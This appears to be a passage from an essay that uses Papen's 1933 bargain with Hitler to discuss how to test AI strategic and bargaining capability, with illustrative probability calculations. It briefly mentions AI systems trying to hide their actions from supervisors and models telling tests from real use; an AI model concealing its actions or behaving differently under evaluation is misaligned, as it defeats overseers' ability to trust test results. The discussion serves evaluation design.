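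Failure would be much weaker evidence. The capable strategist would miss the mark 44 per cent of the time, so an enthusiast who is 95 per cent confident should drop only to 89 per cent. With 100 games and a mark of 23 wins, the strategist would miss it only about 1 time in 20, and failure would lower the enthusiast's confidence to about 48 per cent. A test therefore has to be longer to reassure people than to alarm them, which matters because short tests are cheaper.

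The organisers should also run some games in which nobody can send messages. If the AI wins just as often in those games, it is good at moving armies, and the league results are weak evidence about its bargaining. Another useful test would give an agent and an experienced human buyer the same budget for a year to negotiate with real suppliers who had agreed to take part. Luna's shop had no such comparison.

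Several results should lower concern about strategic capability:

- The system keeps losing long contests to skilled people, even after enthusiasts have chosen its instructions.
- It wins at first, but its lead disappears once opponents have practised against it.
- Successive models improve at mathematics and programming but not at these contests.
- Supervisors who don't know when to expect it catch nearly all of a system's attempts to hide what it is doing, when testers have told it to try.

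The last of these is about leverage as much as ability, and it would most reassure anyone who has to supervise an agent. But some models can tell tests from real use, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an equally clear alarming one.

### What Papen could have asked

The November 1932 election fails the same standard, since it measured Hitler's support and not his skill. Papen needed to know how the Nazis had behaved when a partner relied on their promises, or on a shared government, to restrain them.

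Middle-class and conservative parties had already formed a coalition with the Nazis in the state of Thuringia, where Wilhelm Frick became minister of the interior and education in January 1930. He used the post to put Nazis into the police and the schools. His partners turned against him, and in April 1931 the state parliament voted him out. Papen could have taken some comfort from Frick's removal, but a few days of asking Frick's former colleagues would have told him why the Nazis wanted interior ministries and how much damage Frick did before he was removed. In January 1933 Frick got the national interior ministry and Göring the Prussian one.

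Hugenberg came closest to a proper test of Hitler's intentions when he proposed keeping the Prussian police out of either party's hands. A leader who was content to share power could have accepted, but Hitler refused before the cabinet took office. The refusal wasn't conclusive, since other parties would also have liked to control the police. Suppose, again only for illustration, that it was three times likelier from a man who meant to break free of his partners than from one who didn't, and that Hitler's breaking of his 1932 understanding with Schleicher was equally strong evidence. Someone who began by putting the chance that Hitler meant to break free at 20 per cent would then put it at 69 per cent. Acceptance would have been reassuring only if control of the police had been transferred before Hitler's appointment, because Schleicher had already made concessions in return for a promise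 that Hitler then broke.

Whether Papen had reason to inquire depends on what he wanted. A few conversations were little effort for someone handing over the government of Germany, but they were a risk for someone who wanted Schleicher out within days, because a bad answer would have left him without a partner or a way back into office. He also believed that Hindenburg's trust would let him correct any mistake, and people rarely spend much effort checking a decision they expect to be able to reverse. Kleist-Schmenzin, who stood to gain nothing from the bargain, gave him an independent opinion unasked and, by his own account, got only Papen's boast about pushing Hitler into a corner in reply.
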